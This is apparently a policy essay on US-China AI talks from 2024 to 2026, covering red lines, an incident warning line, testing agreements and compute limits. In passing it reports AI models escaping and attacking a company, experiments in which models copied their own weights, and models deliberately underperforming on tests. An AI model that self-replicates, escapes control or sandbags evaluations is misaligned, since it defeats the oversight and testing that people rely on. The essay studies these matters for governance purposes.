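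The damage a small violation could do also matters. Fifty hidden launchers would have added about 2% to the Soviet total in 1972, and the two countries could have destroyed each other with or without them. As Coe and Vaynman note, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. A ban on superintelligence is a limit of zero, and on the strongest version of race framing, one hidden project could be decisive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a treaty that would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. People who doubt that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence have less reason to worry about cheating, because they would expect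 a successful violation to be a serious setback but not to destroy the country.

Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments owned the missiles they agreed to scrap. Congress could hold back American missile defense by refusing to fund it, but AI companies raise their own money. A treaty would therefore need domestic laws behind it, and Chinese officials would want to know whether an American court might strike those laws down. A treaty is still possible, since inspectors already visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The chemical industry had pressed for rules that protect its trade secrets.

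It is harder to verify the elimination of AI models than of missiles because models can be copied. When the Soviets blew up an SS-20 under the INF Treaty, American inspectors could watch it being destroyed. Nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model, and no treaty can recall a model that Moonshot has already published. An AI version of the INF Treaty would therefore have to require the destruction of chips.

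AI also changes much faster than missiles did. The SALT I negotiations took 30 months. If the United States and China had begun talks of that length when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, they would finish in January 2029. Moonshot released K3's successor after three months. A fixed cap on training compute would also allow more capable models every year as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same amount of compute would achieve as much after five years as 3⁵, or 243, times that amount at the start. SALT I had the same flaw, since it capped launchers while warheads multiplied, but the added warheads took most of a decade to deploy. It also created a standing commission where the two sides could discuss disputes over the agreement's wording. An AI treaty would need a commission that could also lower the cap quickly, so each government would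 be agreeing to limits it had not yet seen.

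## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed on a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue and a warning line. Bessent says that the two presidents also reached an understanding about AI in military decisions. The two governments have published about a page of text in total on these points, and the American and Chinese versions differ slightly. They have not started to negotiate an AI treaty.

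### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them near San Francisco. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Geneva talks as "setting up the table". The two sides published separate accounts, issued no joint statement and started no joint project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls.

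The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included specialists in AI safety. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese team, and the ministries that deal with the technology only assisted. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing mainly wanted to steady its relations with Washington, while Washington wanted to manage specific risks. A government can do much to steady relations simply by attending, which may be why the meeting was friendly but produced no results.

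After Biden and Xi held their last meeting, in Lima on November 16, 2024, the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France already had this policy, and in May an American arms-control official, Paul Dean, had publicly asked China and Russia to adopt it. In September China had declined to endorse a document with similar language, which about 60 countries supported at a conference on military AI in Seoul. So between September and November China changed at least what it was willing to say, while the United States restated its existing policy.

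The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. Either country may still use AI to interpret the radar and satellite data on which a president would base that decision. Suppose an AI system's analysis indicates that 200 missiles are on their way and that the president has ten minutes to respond. Under the Lima statement, the president is still in control, though in practice the only decision left is whether to trust the analysis.

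### The talks restart

Until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his second administration showed little interest in AI safety talks with China, and the two governments argued about chips instead. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, though the White House had not formally announced one. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, and that he wanted some although it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing".

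Bessent thought that Beijing wanted to talk because it was behind, while Chinese commentators, according to Asia Times (2026), thought that Washington wanted to talk because it feared falling behind, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more practical reason from former American officials, who said that Washington would learn about China's advances and weaknesses through the talks. That is a good reason to hold talks, but a government interested only in winning the race would have the same reason.

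In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that US and Chinese officials would hold AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington. They did so during a round of trade negotiations, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism".

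Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but now tariff negotiators were in charge, with Bessent on the American side. This helps because Bessent sees his Chinese counterparts regularly and plainly has Trump's support, but it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The September summit extended the trade truce by only two months. Beijing has also broken off security talks over unrelated disputes. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

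### One agreement in two versions

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House published the results late on the last evening in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing published its own list the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
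|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Subject of the talks | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |

The substance is the same. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives Beijing's full list, with AI seventh of eight items. A separate paragraph commits the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The Associated Press saw no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the agency that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management might make stability between the two countries more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a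 new AI safety channel*, 2026).

The White House also said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing's list doesn't mention this and uses "AI" throughout. In Xinhua's Chinese report on the White House talks of September 24, even Trump talks about 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI. By November, Beijing had made a small concession by using Trump's term when reporting his words. In Xinhua's Chinese report on the Shenzhen meeting, Trump proposes cooperation on 超级智能, "super intelligence", while Xi still talks about 人工智能.

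超级智能, like "superintelligence" in English, normally means AI far beyond human ability. If "SI" can also refer to AI in general, a promise about it could cover even spam filters, or it could cover no system that exists yet. The ambiguity would be harmless if the two governments never wrote anything binding, but negotiators will need a definition before they can agree on a limit. So far they haven't agreed on anything that requires one.

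The two governments also disagree about where the rules should come from. On September 28 a reporter asked Guo whether the new arrangement followed the American approach, which is narrower than China's and concentrates on safety and warnings. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and said that China was also willing to talk directly with the United States. Guo didn't dispute that the arrangement resembled the American approach, and Beijing seems to have accepted the arrangement as an addition to its own program.

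### What counts as an incident

Neither government has explained when it would use the warning line. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent said in a November speech that the two countries "are establishing" the line so that either can promptly warn the other about a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't cover who would answer the line or what would happen after a warning.

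The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why the definition matters. Washington would have had no reason to call Beijing under a narrow definition, because OpenAI's escaped models had attacked only another American company. A broader definition would have called for immediate contact, because Chinese developers also keep their models on Hugging Face and nobody could be sure where the escaped models would go next. A duty officer would have had to choose between these definitions at short notice.

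A government also has reasons not to call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting an accident does it 10 units of harm through embarrassment. If it keeps quiet and the other side traces the accident, the risk of the accident being mistaken for an attack counts as 50 units. The expected harm from silence is therefore 50*t*, where *t* is the chance of the accident being traced, and the government should call only if *t* is above 20%. It will mostly report accidents that the other side would probably have discovered anyway.

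The two governments could improve on this without giving up any technology. If they promised not to answer an honest warning with sanctions, and this cut the loss from admitting an accident from 10 to 3, a government should call whenever *t* was above 6%. American aviation has a similar rule, under which pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator.

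An AI warning by phone would also depend on the other side answering. The American and Chinese defense ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. Chinese leaders might be more willing to take a call about an AI threat, because it would give them something useful, such as a list of network addresses to block, rather than a complaint. But if an American AI had already damaged Chinese hospitals, they might again decide that taking the call would look weak.

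The line also can't prevent the accidents reported over it. Writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin in November, Abiri calls the line a good first step and argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Abiri thinks this is being held back by a belief that has already become US policy.

### Shenzhen

There was some friction between the two governments in the days before the next summit. On November 16, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was asked about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries, and she objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI, according to China News Service. The same day, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips and rented compute.

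Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen coordination, guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports.

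Xi had said much the same about human control in September. On both occasions reporters contrasted his remarks with Trump's reluctance, in The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) and in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The contrast is weak evidence that China wants an agreement and America is the obstacle, because "human control" is easy to support and Xi did not propose a rule that would slow a Chinese company down.

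The most specific claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview.

Beijing does not appear to have confirmed this. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions, and its only sentence on control is Xi's general one. Xi may have agreed to the military point and Chinese officials left it out, since such accounts leave out a lot, or Bessent may have turned Xi's general sentence into something more definite. Trump's remark about "joint guardrails" the same day doesn't settle the question. Until Beijing confirms the agreement or somebody publishes a text, it is safest to treat the claim as one side's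 description of a conversation.

Even Bessent's description leaves open what the agreement would forbid, because he gave three different rules. Besides the sentence about "any military decisions", he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. Some warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The first rule would seem to forbid that, while the third would allow it and would also let AI pick every target once a general had started the operation.

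"Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers an officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets in ten minutes, an average of 0.6 seconds each.

### Did the November exchange happen?

There is no public sign that officials held the separate AI session promised in both September texts. On November 17, EconoTimes described it as still due. Abiri's essay, which Caixin published on November 24, five days after the presidents met, still described it as scheduled for that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of it.

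The dialogue has had one known session, in September, before the summit that formally created it. The officials may have met quietly, or both governments may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since neither text specified who would take part. The American text used "by November" and the Chinese text "in November", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American one.

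A missed meeting wouldn't mean much by itself, since governments often postpone meetings and the same officials were busy preparing a summit. It would mean more if the two sides had nothing to put on the agenda.

### The scientists' red lines

The statements from Lima and Shenzhen cover how armies use AI, not what companies may build. Scientists from both countries have proposed red lines that would limit what companies may build.

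The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers. In March 2024 they published a list of red lines in Beijing. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and that none should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The list also rules out AI that seeks power, carries out serious cyberattacks on its own, or misleads its makers about whether it can do any of these things.

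The journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, asking governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, which is now less than four weeks away. Washington and Beijing have clearly addressed only one of the Call's suggested red lines, a ban on letting AI control nuclear weapons.

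Putting the governments' statements next to the scientists' proposals shows how differently a red line can work:

| Red line | Could outsiders see a breach? | What would a government give up? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use (Lima) | Almost certainly not | Nothing it is known to want |
| Humans take part in military decisions (Bessent's account of Shenzhen) | Rarely | Very little or a great deal, depending on the wording |
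| No AI copies itself without approval | Often, if the copies spread | Almost nothing |
| No AI helps to design weapons of mass destruction | Yes for open-weight models, rarely for others | Some releases of open weights |
| No AI improves itself without approval | Almost never | Possibly the fastest route to better AI |

None of these lines carries a penalty for crossing it. Neither the Lima statement nor Bessent mentioned what would follow a breach, and the scientists mostly leave that to governments. If Washington discovered that Beijing had connected an AI to its missiles, it could protest or do the same.

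Such promises can still have value. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but had no inspectors, and countries went on making gas. Europe's major powers still didn't use it against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, largely because each feared retaliation. But Italy had used it in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who couldn't respond in kind. If AI follows this pattern, the United States and China might keep a promise to limit how they use AI against each other but break it against weaker opponents.

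Self-replication looks like the easiest of the scientists' lines to adopt, because no government or company wants its models to spread by themselves. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They put two ordinary models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, on a computer that held the models' own weights and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. So if the scientists' wording forbids the ability to self-replicate, an American and a Chinese company had both crossed the line within nine months of the line's publication, and neither government acted.

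The main danger of self-replication is that a model could spread to computers whose owners don't want it. A model that copies itself on its own machine because someone asked it to poses little risk. A red line against unwanted spread would also be easier to enforce, because the owners of those computers could notice and report it. The two governments could then report it through the warning line. Of all the proposed red lines, this one fits best with what they have already agreed.

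The line on weapons would be more burdensome, especially for China. Anyone can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model, so its developer can reliably comply only by publishing a less capable model or none. As with a testing agreement, American officials could also check China's open models more easily than Chinese officials could check closed American ones.

Race framing matters most for the line on self-improvement. AI already writes most of the code at some frontier companies, so what the line forbids depends on the meaning of "human approval and assistance". If a manager's signature on each training run is enough, the line forbids almost nothing that companies now do, but if people must understand and direct each improvement, it forbids what the leading laboratories are working toward. Someone who expects self-improving AI to bring a decisive advantage would see the stricter reading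 as a promise to stop just before gaining that advantage, with no way to tell whether the other side had stopped too.

### First steps, or the only steps

Rivals can reach at least some agreements while talking about winning the AI race. In May, Trump said that the United States was going to win the race, and days later Beijing announced that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue.

On an optimistic reading, the two governments are gradually learning to cooperate on AI risk. In 2024 they managed one fruitless meeting and one agreed sentence. By late 2026 they had a standing dialogue and at least the promise of a warning line. They got further in 2026, when their leaders spoke openly of winning, than they had under Biden. Fear of the models may explain this better than friendlier relations. Bessent announced the talks in May just after describing the sudden jump in ability of Anthropic's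 Mythos model, and the Hugging Face break-in followed in July. If dangerous models prompted the talks, more dangerous ones might lead to further agreement.

On a pessimistic reading, Washington and Beijing have agreed only to terms that require no sacrifice. None of the terms would have delayed a training run, blocked a release or affected a chip shipment. Bessent came close to saying this himself. He told CNBC that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. On this reading, race framing allows only agreements that don't restrict competition, much as Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice" would predict, and the two governments have already made most of the agreements it allows.

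The pessimists describe the terms correctly, but it is harder to show that race framing kept limits out of them. Nobody has a tested way to verify a limit on self-improvement, and the scientists haven't settled what copying means, so two governments with no interest in racing might have got no further by now. The 1963 hotline is also weak evidence for the optimists' view, because the test ban that followed within weeks had been under negotiation for five years.

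The next few months should provide better evidence, because the two governments can still take steps that wouldn't slow either country's AI. They could define a serious incident, name the offices that will answer the line, and run a drill. Beijing could also confirm what Bessent said about Shenzhen. If all this happens and there is still no progress on limits, the filter explanation will look much stronger. If even these steps don't happen, race framing will be a poor explanation, because taking them wouldn't set either country back in the race. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to decide what to do about the trade truce.

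## Agreements to test for dangerous capabilities

The dialogue that Trump and Xi created in September has no published agenda beyond the "risks and benefits" of AI. Several Americans have proposed agendas that start with testing, because a test doesn't oblige either country to build less. What the two governments would gain and give away depends on what they mean by a testing agreement.

### Methods, results, parallel tests and access

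The governments could share only their methods, such as how to set up a fair test of a model's hacking skill. They could share results, such as a new model's score. They could agree on one test and each run it on their own country's models. Or each could let the other side, or a neutral body, test its models.

| Arrangement | What the other side learns | What the other side can be sure of |
|---|---|---|
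| Sharing methods | What the testers worry about and how skilled they are | Nothing about any model |
| Sharing results | Roughly how capable the models are | Little, unless it trusts the testers' honesty and skill |
| Parallel tests with shared results | How capable the models are, on a common scale | That a low score isn't due to a badly designed test, though the testers could still lie |
| Direct access | How the model responds to whatever the testers try | What that version of the model could do that day, if the testers were good |

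Giving each country direct access to the other's models would mainly open American models to China, since American officials can already test Chinese open-weight models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that found previously unknown flaws in software. In July the US government was still restricting a later version, Mythos 5, to approved American users. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a system's safety without access to it. They are right, but officials in Washington can easily, and reasonably, hear this as a request for American technology.

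Parallel testing might not need a written agreement. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the United States require safety tests for all AI models. Companies that host models, such as Hugging Face, would have to make sure that Chinese open-weight models had passed. China could then set up a similar system or rely on the American one. But Beijing might well see a test that Washington designed alone as a trade barrier.

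### A test for help with biological weapons

Suppose both governments want to know whether a new model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Testers can measure the model's "uplift", the difference between how well people do with it and without it. They might recruit 100 volunteers with no laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and ask each to plan a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing who had used the model.

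Say that 20 of the 50 volunteers with the model succeed, against 10 of the 50 without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) ≈ 17.5 points.

The true uplift could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points, so an American laboratory could honestly report a trivial effect while a Chinese laboratory testing the same model reported a frightening one. Using four times as many volunteers would halve the margin of error. If the two countries agreed on details such as the number of volunteers, they could compare their results. These details are safe to share because they contain no biological information.

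The United States already publishes some work of this kind. In November its testing center asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, according to *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent agency. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale AI, in partnership with the center, published DualChem, a set of test problems for judging a model's risks in chemistry.

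The contents of a biological test are much more dangerous to share. Good questions concentrate on the steps where amateurs fail, and the answer key explains how to get past them. Records of a model helping with those steps would be even more dangerous. Even without answers, the questions could help someone build a model for weapons work, because the score would show whether the model was improving. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) raises this problem and mentions a partial remedy, early versions of secure software that can run a test while keeping its questions private.

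MacCarthy thinks the United States and China should be able to share the best ways of red-teaming models for biological and chemical risks, much as Washington and Moscow worked together on ways to verify arms control. It seems reasonable to share how to organize a red team, but not the prompts that worked, which Singer would keep secret.

The Asia Society suggests that nuclear, biological and chemical risks may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, since neither government wants such weapons to spread. Cyber tests are more awkward to discuss because of Chinese hacking of American infrastructure. But nuclear, biological and chemical tests also contain the most secret information. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since 2024. The agency and Anthropic also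 developed filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers through an industry group. Governments can therefore sometimes share a safeguard without revealing the secrets behind it.

### How a developer could understate a model's ability

The simplest way to get a low score is to put less effort into the testing, for example by making fewer attempts. Kimi K3 finished its simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a tester who made only one attempt would have a 90% chance of seeing it fail. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

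The wording of the prompt also affects a model's score. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks. A developer could lower the score by leaving that instruction out, or by testing the model without the software tools a real attacker would use. It could also leave the safeguards on and count each refusal as a failure to do the task. More dishonestly, it could submit a weaker version of the model, or train the model to do badly at biology and restore the skill afterwards.

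A test can also understate a model's capabilities even when the people involved are honest. Singer notes that developers update models after release and users discover new abilities in them. A model might even recognize that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which the scientists' 2024 red lines would forbid.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they choose. A government that relayed these results would be vouching for the company's claims. Outsiders could detect an understated capability score by repeating the test on an open-weight model, but they can test a closed model only with its safeguards on.

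### What test results reveal about the race

Race framing affects testing agreements differently from most others. Tests need not cause much delay, but their results show who is ahead and by how much.

If Washington reported the scores of an unreleased model, Beijing could learn about a jump in capability months before the public did. If the scores showed a large American lead, Beijing might speed up its own work, steal the model or, at the extreme, consider sabotage. If they showed a small lead, Beijing would know that the lead was fragile. Accurate scores could also calm a government that had imagined something worse. The former American officials in Chow's article valued the talks as a way to learn about China, and Beijing could use them to learn about the United States. A government that believes the winner of the race will gain a decisive advantage therefore wants to see its rival's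 results while withholding its own. If both governments think this way, they will probably share only testing methods, which would not reassure either of them about any particular model.

The two sides could avoid part of this problem by reporting less. In July's simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. If each side reported only whether its best model got past step 15 on average, both would say yes without revealing the gap.

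For hacking, Washington might refuse to share even that. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, American security agencies are developing a classified test to decide which models need special attention. The Asia Society explains that the test is secret because publishing the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations.

Sharing safety methods can also improve a rival's models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers and also more useful. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish research that improves everyone's models from research that helps a rival catch up. A government that cares mainly about AI accidents might accept both kinds, but one that expects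 the leader to win everything would find it very hard to accept the second.

### What rivals could research together

Bucknall and colleagues also consider two other dangers of joint safety research. It could expose secrets about other technology, as when experts need details of a power grid to work out how an AI might attack it. A hostile partner could also use it to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They examine four areas of research for all four dangers.

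They find verification research one of the two less challenging areas. It checks claims that developers have already made, such as how much compute they used to train a model, and better ways of checking probably won't make anyone's AI more capable. They compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner might still build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk.

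The other is writing shared protocols, since these mostly set down what both sides already know. One of their examples is a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on what each side must report and to whom, which the new warning line lacks. The main danger is that governments and companies will try to bend the protocols to their own advantage, as they often do with international standards.

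Shared infrastructure and joint work on evaluations are harder. A computing cluster for safety research could also train dangerous models. Evaluations may involve secrets, and the techniques that bring out a model's full ability in a test also work outside the test. But Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out either area. They think rivals could safely work together on tests for false or biased answers, and on general software for running tests.

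These are judgments rather than measurements, and the paper mostly leaves out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Protocols that only record common knowledge are safe partly because they change little. The finding on verification is still useful because it suggests that research on how to verify a limit may be easier to share than a good test for biological weapons.

American and Chinese researchers already work together a good deal, and far more than their governments do. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner for American authors of AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign authors.

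### Three plans for the dialogue

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July, proposed the least ambitious plan. Senior officials and technical experts from both countries would meet regularly to compare how they test for and reduce a short list of risks, but would not negotiate. The list might include hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and AI mistakes that could wreck critical infrastructure. The two countries would act in "parallel", a term from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, which here means that neither would make its safety measures conditional on the other's. Export controls would stay off the agenda, and Washington would not press China to stop publishing model weights.

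Nobody can cheat on this arrangement, because nobody promises anything. But it can't solve a trust dilemma, because it gives neither side a promise to rely on. What it could change is how dangerous each government thinks AI is. In the earlier worked example, a Chinese government that put the chance of catastrophe at 5% would race whatever Washington did. If shared tests convinced it that the chance was above about 13%, it would prefer joint restraint, and the two governments would have something to negotiate. (The tests might instead convince Washington that the danger was only 5%.)

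MacCarthy and Schonander thought it was unrealistic to expect a crisis-management mechanism with defined red lines in the next phase. Two months later, the governments announced their warning line without defining any red lines.

Singer's plan, which the Carnegie Endowment published in May, also starts with an exchange on testing for extreme risks. But Singer thinks AI needs baseline standards, like the crash tests cars go through before sale, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the talks to aim even for shared norms. Singer is more hopeful than in 2024, partly because the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results were similar to Anthropic's. This is one person's comparison and covers one Chinese laboratory, but it suggests Chinese and American testers can reach similar conclusions separately.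 Singer also wants Washington to consult AI developers, who know best which details would give away trade secrets, but to keep in mind that they have their own interests.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published the most ambitious plan. It wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines for the risks of AI that rapidly improves as it takes over AI research. It also wants the two countries to start discussing which technologies they would use to verify compliance, and whether they or a third party would audit it. It cites as a precedent the safety commitments that both American and Chinese companies signed in Seoul in 2024.

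More generally, the Institute wants governments to set thresholds in advance and act only if AI research crosses them. Joint guidelines of this kind would be easier to sign because they require no action until a threshold is crossed, but they would be tempting to abandon once governments had to act.

The Institute also recommends tighter export controls that could raise American compute from about ten times China's to well over a hundred times. It argues that a longer lead would give Washington more time to manage the risks and more leverage in talks. Beijing would therefore be writing guidelines with a government that was trying to increase its compute advantage over China tenfold.

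Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) gives a Chinese view. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that the two sides were considering three subjects for the talks: AI models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-weight models. Tests could help with all three, though militaries would be reluctant to share tests of their weapons. But Fudan's analysts also expected the talks to cover export controls, because trade negotiators were in charge, and none of the three American plans would ease those controls for China.

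### Who would do the testing

Neither country has an agency that both understands frontier models and can stop their release. The Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and expects a working arrangement to take at least one or two years of talks.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration has much of the authority. It requires companies to register generative AI services and developers of large language models to provide security assessments. But its main job is controlling online information, and most of the experts on extreme risks work elsewhere. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that a group of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, seems the obvious partner for an American testing agency. It doesn't test models itself, but members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on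 an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

China has an official list of risks that the two sides could start from. In September 2025, its cybersecurity standards committee published a framework that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and grades risks by severity.

CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and had renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests concentrate on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't block a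 release. The US government would therefore probably need the companies' consent to share the test results with China.

The June executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models for classified tests, but this is voluntary too. In early August, the White House finalized a framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). CBS News reported that the White House still had not published the framework five weeks later (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

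By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a small organization with unstable leadership. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to provide at least $84 million. One director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and in November the center still had no permanent head.

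Officials have also asked the center's staff to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and prominence. For talks with China, the change could narrow the gap between those with expertise and those with authority, but it would also give Beijing more reason to doubt the center's results.

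In June, administration officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its model evaluations, and it still wasn't publishing them in November. Its joint report with Britain on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, seems to have been an exception. The center still publishes its methods, such as the November draft on uplift. To share results on American models, Washington would have to give the Chinese government information that it no longer makes public.

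## Limits on frontier development that could be verified

A test tells a government what a company has already built. A verified limit would keep the company from building it, and each government would also need to know that nobody in the other country was building it in secret. Suppose the two presidents agreed that no one would train a model with more than a certain number of operations. Checking compliance would take four things:

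1. a quantity that both sides measure in the same way
2. a way to count it at the sites each country declares
3. a way to find any sites it did not declare
4. enough warning to respond before cheating pays off

Training compute is a reasonably good quantity to limit, though it is only a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing it afterwards is too late. Choosing the compute limit is a separate problem. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could prove that training a model took fewer operations than the limit and still not know whether the model was safe.

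An article in War on the Rocks calls compute monitoring "moderately transparent", because data centers and their power supplies are visible and a treaty could require the owners to hand over logs. It recommends that anyone designing limits on frontier development study the failure to ban underground nuclear tests. In that comparison, the computation inside a data center is harder to detect than the building, just as underground tests were harder to detect than atmospheric ones.

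### How much warning is enough

In the earlier worked example, Washington had to be 75% sure that Beijing would hold back before it made sense to hold back too. That assumed Washington would discover any cheating too late to respond. Suppose instead that inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *d*, and that both countries then go back to racing on equal terms. If a president thinks Beijing is as likely to cheat as to comply, signing is worth

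0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × [−60*d* − 120(1 − *d*)] = 30*d* − 30,

and racing is worth −10. The president should sign if *d* is above two thirds.

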